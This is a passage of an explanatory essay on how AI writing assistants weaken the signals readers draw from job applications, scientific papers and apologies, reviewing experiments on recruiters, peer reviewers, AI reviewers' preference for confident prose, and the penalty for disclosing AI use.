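Tailoring depends partly on what a proposal says, while cover letters are closer to the newsletter example, which concerns polish. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they ran in spring 2024 with 137 students at two Dutch universities. Each student had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some could use ChatGPT 3.5. Two recruiters from the company marked each letter without knowing about the experiment.

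Letters that students wrote with ChatGPT got marks 0.22 standard deviations higher, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The weakest letters gained most, so the marks moved closer together. Language errors fell by 37%, from about 12 per letter to between 7 and 8. But words became 3% longer and the letters harder to read, much as van Nuenen found with newer assistants. The recruiters saw no clear change in the letters' layout and clarity, perhaps because the drop in errors was offset by the harder reading.

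The recruiters were also not detectably more interested in interviewing the students who had ChatGPT. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT improving the letters' openings and closings, while interest in an interview depended mostly on clarity and on the section about the applicant's motivation. Yet 73% of the students' conversations with ChatGPT included a request for content for the motivation section.

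The explanation is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it. The estimated gain was 0.25 standard deviations for openings and 0.15 for motivation, each with a margin of error of more than 0.2, so the two may not differ. The estimate for interviews is just as imprecise. Access to ChatGPT might have lowered the odds of a better interview rating by a quarter or more than doubled them.

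Better spelling can help applicants without misleading employers. In a 2021 experiment, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gave job seekers on a gig-work site a program that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. More of them found work, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. The corrections seem to have made applicants' abilities easier to see. If employers had been relying on errors to spot weak workers, hiding the errors should have led to disappointing hires. This fits the finding that generic polish had no detectable value on Freelancer.com, and it is good news for a writer like Han, whose missing articles aren't a sign of how well she knows cardiology.

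In the pitch-writing experiments described earlier, Cowgill and colleagues knew which fields their writers had worked in, so they could check whether evaluators judged them correctly. The fields were data science and management consulting for jobs, and retail and education for new businesses. The 801 evaluators had hired or invested in the field they were judging. They estimated the chance that each writer had worked in that field, in bands of 20 percentage points.

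Evaluators were not good at telling which pitches came from experts. About half of the pitches came from people with experience. Experts wrote 54% of the pitches in the top band, which evaluators rated at least 80% likely to be by an expert, and 44% of those in the bottom band. Experts' pitches landed in the top band 12.4% of the time and other people's 10.5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, the same as for a verdict of "truthful" in the experiments on lying. These figures combine pitches written with and without ChatGPT, but evaluators evidently had little accuracy for ChatGPT to reduce.

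The table shows how their judgements changed when writers could use ChatGPT.

| Evaluator's judgement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 22% | 19% |
| Confident and wrong | 17% | 16% |
| Anything in between | 61% | 65% |

Evaluators mostly became less sure of themselves. Their average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The 4–9% rise in errors that Cowgill and colleagues report comes from two other measures, evaluators' uncertainty and the logarithm of the squared error, the second of which is very sensitive to the loss of confident correct answers. Evaluators also said they would pay about $2 more, on top of $37, for a background check or market research.

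Style converged far more than evaluators' opinions of the pitches did. With ChatGPT, the variance of a standard readability score fell by 56%, but the variance of quality ratings fell by only about 9%, so evaluators must have been judging much more than how hard the prose was to read. They still rated experts' pitches higher than non-experts', by 0.13 points on a five-point scale with ChatGPT and 0.18 without it.

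In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues tested how knowing about ChatGPT's help affects readers' judgements. 401 recruiters each rated five letters from the first experiment. Some knew nothing about AI use, some knew that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, and some knew exactly which ones. Knowing did not lower the marks of the assisted letters, so there was no disclosure penalty. But recruiters who knew that a letter was unassisted marked it higher than those who knew only that some letters had help, and the difference was largest for the strongest letters.

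Recruiters who knew nothing about AI use liked the strong unassisted letters about as much as recruiters who were certain the letters were unassisted. Recruiters left to guess rated them lower. The researchers conclude that recruiters reward applicants for writing unaided, but suspicion may have lowered the ratings and certainty restored them. That would fit the losses of freelancers who wrote their own proposals. However, the comparison of the strongest letters rests on only two written with help and two without, so an oddity in any one of them could have affected the result.

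### Tailoring and style are different cues

The five studies agree that AI weakens written applications as evidence, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Study | The cue | What it is checked against | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galdin and Silbert | Tailoring, with some points for generic quality | Five-star jobs, and ability inferred from a model | No longer predicts five-star jobs |
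| Cui and colleagues | Words shared with the job post | Employers' callbacks and offers | Link with callbacks roughly halves |
| Abbas Nejad and colleagues | Recruiters' marks for a cover letter | Recruiters' interest in an interview | Marks rise, with no clear change in interest |
| Cowgill and colleagues | The whole pitch | Writers' actual experience | Evaluators less certain who is an expert |
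| *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI age* | The description of a loan | Lenders' returns, in a simulation | Less soft information and lower returns |

The strongest evidence comes from Freelancer.com and concerns how well workers tailored proposals to the job post, which is mostly not a matter of style. Cui and colleagues chose a measure that ignores word order and sentence structure, and they leave style to later research. In Galdin and Silbert's data, tailoring became uninformative because workers no longer had to read the job post to produce it. Convergence cannot explain the change, since the proposals became more varied. A uniform style could also make style less useful as a cue, but only where style had been informative, and the one direct test on the site found no sign that employers valued polish.

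A language model that scores tailoring may be biased toward AI prose. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT mark their students' letters, it gave higher scores to the ones it had helped to write. But the simple word count that Cui and colleagues used shows the same jump in tailoring and the same loss of value, so such a bias can't explain the whole result.

### Longer letters and fuller records

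Most of the freelancers' proposals took less than two minutes to write, and almost none came from anyone who had worked for the employer before. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers on the site get around 60 applications within a few minutes. An AI assistant can easily match everything a worker would have put into a proposal under those conditions. A cover letter that takes an hour may leave more for the applicant to supply, such as her reasons for wanting the job. But the Dutch students used ChatGPT 3.5, which was already an old model at the time, and a current model given an applicant's CV and a few notes might well explain her motivation convincingly.

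Freelancer.com also shows employers each worker's ratings and past jobs. Cui and colleagues warn that losing a written cue could do more harm where readers have less other information, as with school-leavers or college applicants. The site limits how many applications a worker can send, too. Without such a limit, workers could send so many easily produced applications that even an informative letter might go unread.

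The man with two letters has no ratings or finished jobs to guide him. He is most like the employers who had not hired before, who discounted tailoring only about half as much as experienced employers did. If a letter discusses his kidneys, he may assume the writer has thought about his case, but an AI assistant can add such a paragraph in seconds from what he told the newsletter.

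## Competence cues in science

Peer reviewers know the field and are supposed to read the whole argument, so they ought to need stylistic cues less than most readers do. But they seldom rerun experiments, so they must take much of what a paper reports on trust. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. Kostakos thinks AI has made both signs unreliable and that reviewers should now mostly ignore the writing, as some may already be doing.

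### What complex prose went with before

Most research on this question measures how hard a text is to read with the Flesch reading-ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A higher score means easier reading. Dunne's note about the blood thinner scores about 80, and the assistant's version about 50. Sentences average 18 words in both, so the difference comes almost entirely from the longer words in the assistant's version.

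Scientific articles that are harder to read have often been more successful. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, cite a study of 4.3 million articles in which those with more complex abstracts had more citations. The link with experts' opinions of quality is weaker. They also examined 99,277 articles from the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment in which experts graded the work of British universities. Articles with harder abstracts tended to come from departments with better grades in 9 of 34 fields, but from departments with worse grades in six others, including education and politics. The grades of individual articles no longer exist, so the analysis used departmental averages, which probably make the links look weaker than they were.

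Evidence on acceptance is less consistent. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied 28,358 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Papers with easier writing had a slight advantage up to 2023, and afterwards papers with harder writing in short sentences did. When Zheng repeated the comparison using abstracts instead of full papers, the early result reversed and the later one disappeared. After allowing for the number of authors, no readability score made a significant difference. Complex prose was therefore a weak cue even before ChatGPT, and whether it was a good or bad sign depended on the field and on how researchers measured it.

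### Papers with and without AI assistance

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked at assisted and unassisted papers separately. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers shared online, often before peer review) posted from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from the Social Science Research Network (SSRN) and 221,000 from the biology archive bioRxiv.

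To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. Their detector used these frequencies to estimate how closely a later abstract resembled AI prose, and they counted papers above a threshold as assisted. They measured complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch score, and quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

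Among papers written without AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. This reversal appeared in all three archives, and also when Kusumegi and colleagues measured long words, "-ing" clauses or promotional language instead. Many of the preprints had been online for only a few months, which left little time for publication, but the same pattern appeared in the scores from about 28,000 reviews of all 7,243 submissions to ICLR's 2024 conference.

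A reader who knew which papers were written with AI help could treat complex prose as a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. Most reviewers don't know, so they learn less from complexity than they would if they could separate the two groups.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But their only evidence that the research is weak is that reviewers and editors rejected it, so the prose can't have fooled those readers very often. Reviewers may also have rejected papers because they disliked AI prose, which could produce the same reversal even if the research was good. Or AI may have written a larger share of the most complex assisted papers, and people who leave more of the writing to AI may tend to do weaker research.

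Other evidence suggests that AI prose does not impress experts. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared ICLR papers that a detector classed as AI-assisted with other ICLR papers. Reviewers who showed no sign of using AI gave the assisted papers an average of 4.15 out of 10 and the others 5.12. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to a leading management journal have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, mainly because of AI-generated text, and that editors reject the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers.

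Polished writing may still take up editors' time. In the panel discussion *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one editor reported that papers whose authors had used AI carefully were harder to reject at first sight, so more of them went on to associate editors. Another said he now rejected papers more quickly, though he couldn't tell whether AI was responsible for the bad ones. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that AI assistance was not simply a marker of lower quality among 69,209 health-informatics articles, although all of these had already passed peer review.

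### Who writes more, and who gets read

AI assistance also seems to help people publish more. Kusumegi and colleagues compared researchers' output before and after their first AI-assisted paper with the output of similar researchers who had no assisted papers. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains ranged from 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and from 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This difference fits the idea that an assistant saves the most time for people like Han, who write in a second language.

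These researchers could lose some of that advantage. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer learn much from prose may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. One of the editors on the panel similarly feared that overwhelmed colleagues would keep publishing familiar names.

Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of these differences. Authors chose whether to use it, and those who post many papers give the detector more chances to flag one, so the apparent date of adoption depends partly on output. The detector uses only abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. The "assisted" group may therefore overrepresent people who didn't bother to edit, and they may be less careful researchers too. The data also end in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived.

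### Did the reviewers change or the papers?

If reviewers give elaborate prose less credit than they used to, the reason may be that they stopped rewarding the style or that the papers written in it got worse. Zheng tries to separate these explanations by using a machine as a second reviewer. Its standards cannot have changed, because it reviewed every paper within the same three months.

The study covers 32,638 papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025. People wrote 124,615 reviews of them, each in the year of submission. For *Gen-Review* (2025), Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues generated the machine reviews between February and April 2025 by submitting the papers to ChatPDF, a service that then ran on versions of GPT-4o. Because the machine reviews all date from those months, if the machine rewards a cue less in the 2025 papers than in the 2018 ones, the papers must be responsible.

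Zheng's main cue is complex general vocabulary, meaning words of three or more syllables that aren't technical terms in the field. Technical terms count separately, since they mostly show what a paper is about. For each year, Zheng estimated how many standard deviations a score rose when complex vocabulary rose by one standard deviation, with the other cues and the length of the abstract held constant. This is the reviewer's weight on the cue, and the calculation is then

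change in people's preferences = change in the human weight − change in the machine's weight.

For example, if the human weight fell by 0.10 and the machine weight by 0.04, Zheng would attribute 0.04 of the human decline to the papers and the remaining 0.06 to the reviewers.

| Year | Human weight on complex general vocabulary | Machine's weight on it | Human weight on varied sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
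| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 | +0.015 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 | +0.043 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 | +0.033 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 | +0.052 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 | +0.033 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 | +0.043 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 | +0.050 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 | +0.030 |

The weight of complex vocabulary in human scores falls from +0.142 to −0.015, while its weight in the machine's scores stays near +0.08. The +0.142 figure comes from only 922 papers and has a margin of error of almost 0.08, so comparing periods of several years is safer. In 2018–2020, moving from a typical abstract to one at the 90th percentile for complex vocabulary raised human scores by 0.075 standard deviations and machine scores by 0.109. In 2023–2025, the same change raised human scores by 0.002 and machine scores by 0.094. Meanwhile, complex vocabulary in the average abstract grew by about a third.

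Human reviewers still give higher scores to abstracts that mix long and short sentences, but the mix doesn't affect the machine's scores. Sentence length in abstracts has varied slightly less since 2023, so reviewers may like variety that assistants tend to remove. Authors could easily ask an assistant to restore it. This matters little in any case, because Zheng's four text measures together explained only 2% of the variation in human scores in 2018 and 0.2% in 2025.

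### The assumption behind the fixed reviewer

The subtraction gives the right answer only if a change in the papers would move both weights by about the same amount. Zheng requires only that it should not move them in opposite directions, but that isn't enough. Suppose a reviewer responds directly to a cue with strength *w* and to the quality of the research with strength *s*, and the correlation between cue and quality is *r*. With everything measured in standard deviations, the weight that Zheng would observe is

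*w* + *sr*.

For example, human reviewers might not care about long words (*w* = 0) but recognise good research (*s* = 0.7), while a machine scores papers higher for long words (*w* = 0.08) but cannot judge research (*s* = 0). Before AI assistants, better researchers used more long words, and *r* was 0.2. Afterwards everyone uses them, and *r* is 0. The human weight falls from 0.14 to 0 and the machine's stays at 0.08, even though no reviewer's preferences have changed. This is very close to Zheng's result.

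The machine does seem to have been a poor judge of research. When Demetrio and colleagues asked it for a review without hinting at a verdict, it rated all but a few dozen of some 27,000 papers above the acceptance threshold. (They also asked for a positive and a negative review of each paper, although Zheng describes a single prompt. This matters less, since the mixture was much the same every year.)

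Zheng tested the assumption by repeating the analysis with 40 random lists of ordinary words, and none showed a comparable fall. This is good evidence that reviewers didn't just become less responsive to wording in general. But the test can't rule out the imaginary case above, because randomly chosen words would not have become more common in weak papers.

In 2024 and 2025, reviewers gave separate marks for soundness and presentation. After adjusting for the number of authors, papers with more complex vocabulary had slightly lower marks for soundness, but vocabulary had no detectable link with marks for presentation. This looks more like reviewers finding weak research than disliking long words, but the evidence is only suggestive, because Zheng doesn't interpret it this way and withdrew an earlier claim about how the two marks differ.

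The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on ChatGPT. The human weight was already close to zero for the 2023 conference, for which researchers submitted papers in September 2022. Zheng says that reviewers judged those papers after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and many reviewers may have written their reviews by then. Reviewers' own use of AI is unlikely to explain the later fall. Sharma and colleagues found substantial AI text in 27% of reviews at the latest ICLR they studied, but if those reviewers had relied on an AI like Zheng's, that would have raised the human weight.

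Zheng has not quite shown that reviewers learned to discount complex vocabulary, because they may have been judging the research all along. Either way, by 2025 such vocabulary no longer got authors higher scores from human reviewers.

### Machines that still reward style

Complex writing may still earn researchers higher scores from machines. Conferences have begun to use AI reviewers officially, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large pilot at AAAI's 2026 conference. Kousha and Thelwall had ChatGPT grade their British articles from titles and abstracts alone. Its scores rose with complexity in 23 of the 34 fields, compared with 9 for the experts. In engineering, the correlation with complexity was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.07 for the experts' departmental averages. The experts did their grading before ChatGPT existed, so their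 low attention to complexity wasn't a response to it.

Harder abstracts might describe the kind of research that ChatGPT prefers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, avoided this problem by giving AI reviewers the same research in different styles. They took 504 papers from ICLR's 2026 conference, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one with more confidence or more hedging. They told it to leave the methods, results and scope of the claims unchanged. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately.

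| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

All six models favored the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the hedged version.

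Most of this seems to be a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. A reviewer who marks down a method that "appears" to work is responding to more than style, since the hedge also weakens the claim. But both versions reported the results, and a good reviewer should be able to judge those without relying on the authors' tone. An author who knows the limits of the evidence could lose marks for admitting them, just as Dunne might for saying he doesn't know about the kidneys.

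Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared versions with features typical of native and non-native English, and found no significant preference. This is only partly reassuring for Han. Both versions were grammatical and differed in features such as range of vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI reviewer would treat her missing articles. No people reviewed the rewritten papers, and human reviewers might prefer confident prose just as much.

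AI reviewers don't always favour AI writing. On *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform with AI reviewers, AI-generated submissions got lower average scores than human ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. Sharma and colleagues at first found that AI-assisted reviews were especially lenient toward AI-assisted papers. After controlling for paper quality, they found that these reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and that a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

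Zheng warns that an automated judge could keep rewarding a cue after people have stopped. A judge trained on a conference's reviewer scores from 2018 to 2020 would learn to give credit for complex vocabulary. Zheng predicts that the older the scores, the more an author could gain by rewriting alone. The study did not test this prediction, because the machine it used was not trained to imitate ICLR's reviewers.

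Organisers might miss the problem if they checked only how well the judge agreed with people. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.245, not far below the typical figure of about 0.34 between human reviewers, though that is a slightly different measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers better than they agreed with one another, yet it had the strongest preference for confident prose in the experiment.

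Human reviewers who use AI may bring some of its habits into their reviews. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, examined reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. They found that reviewers have written more about surface clarity and less about originality since language models arrived. The change was clearer in reviews that showed signs of AI assistance.

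Authors can also practise on an AI reviewer in a way they can't on a human one. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which repeated feedback from an AI reviewer helped tune papers to its preferences. On AiraXiv, revised papers generally got higher scores from the AI reviewers than the first versions, and the platform's developers treat this as a sign of better work. It may be, but scores would also rise if authors had only learned which features the AI reviewers score highly.

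Authors adjust to how a conference's official AI reviewer judges papers, so the reviewer, unlike the man with two letters, could gain from deliberately underweighting a cue, as Frankel and Kartik advise. The organisers would first have to find out which cues raise its scores, for instance by giving it the same paper in two styles, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did.

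## Sincerity cues in personal messages

Someone who receives an apology can't check whether the writer is sorry, and the wording is little help because almost everyone who apologises writes much the same thing. "I'm so sorry I let you down" takes seconds to type, and people who feel no regret type it too. Thank-you notes and condolences are just as conventional, so recipients tend to look for signs that the writer made an effort.

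Suppose Dunne, after a few more letters, offers to drive the man with the irregular heartbeat to his appointment and then forgets. The man misses it and has to wait another six weeks. Dunne writes to apologise.

### What effort can show

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses "mental proof" to mean an observable action that gives others good reason to believe something about the mind of the person performing it. On this account, a good apology proves two things. Dunne's effort shows that he values the friendship, and what he writes about the incident shows that he understands the harm. The apology fails if it is heartfelt but addresses the wrong thing, or if it is accurate but he seems to have dashed it off.

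The trouble someone takes over an apology can be a costly signal of sincerity. In Spence's example of costly signalling, abler applicants got more education because it was easier for them. People who are sorry don't necessarily find apologies easier to write, but they have more to gain from forgiveness. Suppose that forgiveness is worth an hour's effort to someone who values the friendship and ten minutes' effort to someone who doesn't. If a convincing apology takes half an hour, only people who value the friendship will write one. That is still true if an AI assistant cuts the work to fifteen minutes. If it cuts the work to two minutes, everyone will send a convincing apology, and the recipient will learn nothing from getting one.

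Even before AI assistants, a carefully written apology showed that the writer wanted forgiveness, but not necessarily that they felt remorse. Someone hoping to borrow money from the person they had wronged might write a long, careful letter without feeling sorry at all.

Understanding is harder to fake. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the psychiatrist Aaron Lazare's four requirements for an effective apology: it should identify who wronged whom, acknowledge in detail what happened, recognise the harm, and affirm that the behaviour broke a social norm. Dunne can do this well only if he knows about the six weeks and has thought about what they will be like for someone worried about his heart. An assistant won't know about the six weeks unless Dunne mentions them, so including them still shows that he remembered. But once it has that detail, the assistant can easily add a sentence about the worry. Such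 a sentence used to be evidence that Dunne had imagined himself in the man's place.

The same reasoning applies to other conventional messages. A condolence note that recalls something the person who died once said shows that the writer knew them and spent time thinking about them. An AI assistant can't supply the memory, but it can turn a bare mention of it into a moving paragraph.

### Longer words in apologies

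Experiments suggest that people treat expense or inconvenience as a sign of sincerity. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) found that an apology seemed more sincere if the offender had paid to send it, or had gone to an early class he wasn't taking in order to deliver it. Lev-Ari (2025), in *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, asked whether wording alone could have a similar effect.

Lev-Ari collected 50 apologies from social media, half of them by celebrities, and compared each with ten other posts by the same person. Excluding very common words such as "the", the words in the apologies were almost one letter longer than those in the other posts. The difference remained after Lev-Ari removed words such as "apologize" and "regret", which are long themselves.

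In a second study, 49 British participants read sets of three apologies that differed in only a few words and ranked them by how apologetic they seemed. In one set, the writer did not mean to "answer in a hostile way", "reply in a combative style" or "respond in a confrontational manner". On average, versions with long words ranked about a third of a place higher than versions with short words that were equally rare. Using rarer words made no clear difference.

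Lev-Ari's explanation is that long words take more effort to produce, and so show a willingness to make an effort. But typing "genuinely" instead of "really" takes only three more keystrokes, which wouldn't deter an insincere writer. If long words do make an apology seem more sincere, they probably work as a gesture, not because the effort deters insincere writers. Lev-Ari acknowledges that some long words may also change the meaning. Admitting that a joke was "exceedingly rude" concedes more than admitting that it was "very rude".

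Neither study measured remorse. The social media study compared apologies with other posts, so it doesn't show whether, or by how much, long words are more common in sincere apologies than in insincere ones.

Van Nuenen found that assistants tend to use longer words whether or not anybody asks for them. An assistant might therefore make Dunne's apology seem slightly more heartfelt even though he put less work into it. It could also make him seem less intelligent, if Oppenheimer's results for long words apply to apologies.

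### The disclosure penalty

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what people think of a sender who uses AI, and whether they suspect AI use when nobody mentions it. In November 2024 they asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a close friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst's job or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long.

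Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and thoughtfulness. Zhu and Molnar put the ratings on a common scale, where 0 is the average for that email, and combined them.

| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it without AI | +0.39 |
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | +0.13 |
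| A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The disclosure penalty is the drop in a sender's rating when readers learn that AI wrote the message. Here, readers rated Alex 1.33 points lower than when Alex wrote the email alone, which is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. One participant wrote that they "would find Alex to be lazy and insincere".

People who had no information about authorship rated Alex as highly as those who knew that Alex had written every word. Zhu and Molnar estimate suspicion by assuming that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average,

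impression = (1 − *p*) × impression if Alex wrote it + *p* × impression if AI wrote it,

where *p* is the probability the reader gives to AI. For participants who knew only that the email might be AI-generated, *p* comes to 19.4%. The same calculation for those with no information gives a figure just below zero, and even the top of its margin of error corresponds to a suspicion of only about 6%.

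The participants knew that many people use AI, but they don't seem to have thought of it when they read Alex's email. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had used a chatbot to write or edit a message, and 46% said they had done so themselves in the past two weeks.

Zhu and Molnar consider impressions of Alex too favourable even among those who knew that AI might have written the email, but this is less clear. The 46% is a share of people, not of messages. The average participant had used a chatbot for messages on 2.25 of the last 14 days, or 16% of them, and perhaps sometimes only for editing. A 19% chance that AI had written a whole email may therefore have been about right. Participants may also have given Alex the benefit of the doubt, since it is worse to accuse a friend wrongly than to be fooled by one, so their ratings would understate their suspicion.

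The 2026 version of the study adds a second experiment with 654 Americans, bringing the total to just over 1,300. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the second experiment took place seven months after the first and used new examples, including text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. The results were the same. Participants with no information assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as one known to have written without AI.

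Participants also rated how well the text reflected the sender's real feelings. Lower ratings for this and for mental effort statistically accounted for the whole disclosure penalty. This fits the idea that readers use effort to judge sincerity, but participants who already had a bad impression of the sender may have given lower ratings on everything. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar adds that frequent users of AI penalised its use slightly less when they knew about it, but were no more likely to suspect it.

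### How the penalty depends on the task and the amount of help

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies with 3,935 British participants. Claessens, Veitch and Everett compared different tasks to test whether readers draw conclusions about a sender's feelings or just dislike laziness or AI in general. People who used AI for love letters, apologies or wedding vows seemed lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy, even when they finished the message themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were open about it. Participants were far less critical of people who used it to write computer code or plan a schedule.

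Claessens and colleagues conclude that low effort matters partly because it suggests that the sender cares less about the task. Since caring matters more in a wedding vow than in a spreadsheet, this would help explain that difference, whereas a general dislike of AI or laziness would not.

Work emails can be both practical and personal, as when a manager writes to offer praise or sympathy. According to PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, a study found that AI-written messages often seemed effective and efficient, but managers who used AI to write them came across as less sincere and caring.

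Alex supposedly sent the assistant's text unchanged, but most people who use an assistant do not. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) included a case in which the sender used AI only to refine and present his thoughts. The 547 participants read a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post, and rated his trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

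| Type of message | JT alone | JT with AI's help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |

Readers trusted JT much less when AI helped with the social media post, but the drop in trust for the work email was small enough to be chance. Readers may expect a post to be more personal than a work email. But the message was an opinion about working from home, so the result may not apply to an apology or a condolence.

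Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite a 2023 experiment on apologies by Glikson and Asscher. Heavy use of AI made an apology seem less sincere and made people less willing to forgive, but using AI to correct spelling or grammar had neither effect. Han could probably let an assistant add the missing articles to a letter of condolence, and tell the recipient, without seeming to care less.

Sahebi and colleagues also found that participants thought it important in general for writers to disclose AI use, and on average did not expect a disclosure to make them think worse of a text. Yet they rated JT worse when AI use was disclosed. About a fifth of those who read that AI had written or helped with the message failed a question about its authorship immediately afterwards, mostly by answering that a human had written it.

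### Has effort stopped showing sincerity?

All these studies show that readers think less of people when they know those people have used AI, but not that personal messages have become a worse guide to sincerity, because Alex was imaginary and had no feelings for participants to judge correctly or incorrectly. If anything, the disclosure penalty shows that readers still care about effort and can avoid giving credit for effort that nobody made when they know about AI use.

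Apparent effort becomes a weaker cue to sincerity only if insincere senders send messages that seem to have taken effort nearly as often as sincere senders do. None of these studies measured this, which would require finding out what senders really felt and comparing their messages with and without AI.

Some of the findings bear indirectly on erosion. People rated Alex highly when they thought Alex had written ChatGPT's emails, so a sender who feels nothing can now get a considerate message in seconds. *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs. actual* (Dolan, 2023) provides some evidence from conversations between real people, describing research on a chat tool that suggested replies. People used more positive language with the tool and thought better of each other, but they thought worse of a partner they suspected of using it. Some of the warmth in their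 messages may therefore have come from the tool, although using it may also have put them in a friendlier mood.

As with polish, how much this cue weakens depends on who uses an assistant. Suppose that half of all people who apologise are sincere, and that without assistants 70% of the sincere and 20% of the insincere write thoughtful apologies. An assistant writes a thoughtful apology for anyone who asks.

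| Who uses the assistant | Chance that a thoughtful apology is sincere |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 78% |
| 40% of each group | 61% |
| 20% of the sincere, 60% of the others | 53% |

The assistant writes for 40% of senders in both of the last two rows, but the cue is almost useless when most of those senders are insincere. Such uneven use is plausible. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which people imagined using AI for messages such as love letters and birthday cards. Participants expected to feel guilty, but less so if the recipient was only an acquaintance. If guilt mostly stops people who care about the recipient from using AI, a thoughtful message becomes a less reliable sign of caring.

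However, imagined guilt may not affect what people do. Someone who cares a great deal may also use an assistant for fear of writing the wrong thing to a friend whose husband has just died. The cue has probably weakened, but it is impossible to say by how much because nobody knows which of these tendencies is stronger.

If Zhu and Molnar's participants are typical, recipients have not adjusted. They would still treat a thoughtful apology as 78% likely to be sincere when the true figure was 61% or 53%. Senders have little reason to correct them, because they can avoid the disclosure penalty by staying silent.

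People expect others to use AI when a researcher asks them about it. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study by Zoe Purcell and colleagues in which Americans rated the likelihood that others would use AI communication tools at 71 out of 100, and their own likelihood at 40. The data are from 2021 and 2022, and some of the tools altered voices or faces instead of text. Still, readers seem to have some suspicion that others use AI but don't apply it to the message they are reading. Even if they did, they might not be able to tell which messages were AI-written.

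### The greeting-card objection

People have long accepted borrowed words as sincere. The verse in a birthday card is written by a stranger to both sender and recipient, yet the recipient doesn't usually conclude that the sender doesn't care. It can seem unfair to treat a paragraph from ChatGPT differently.

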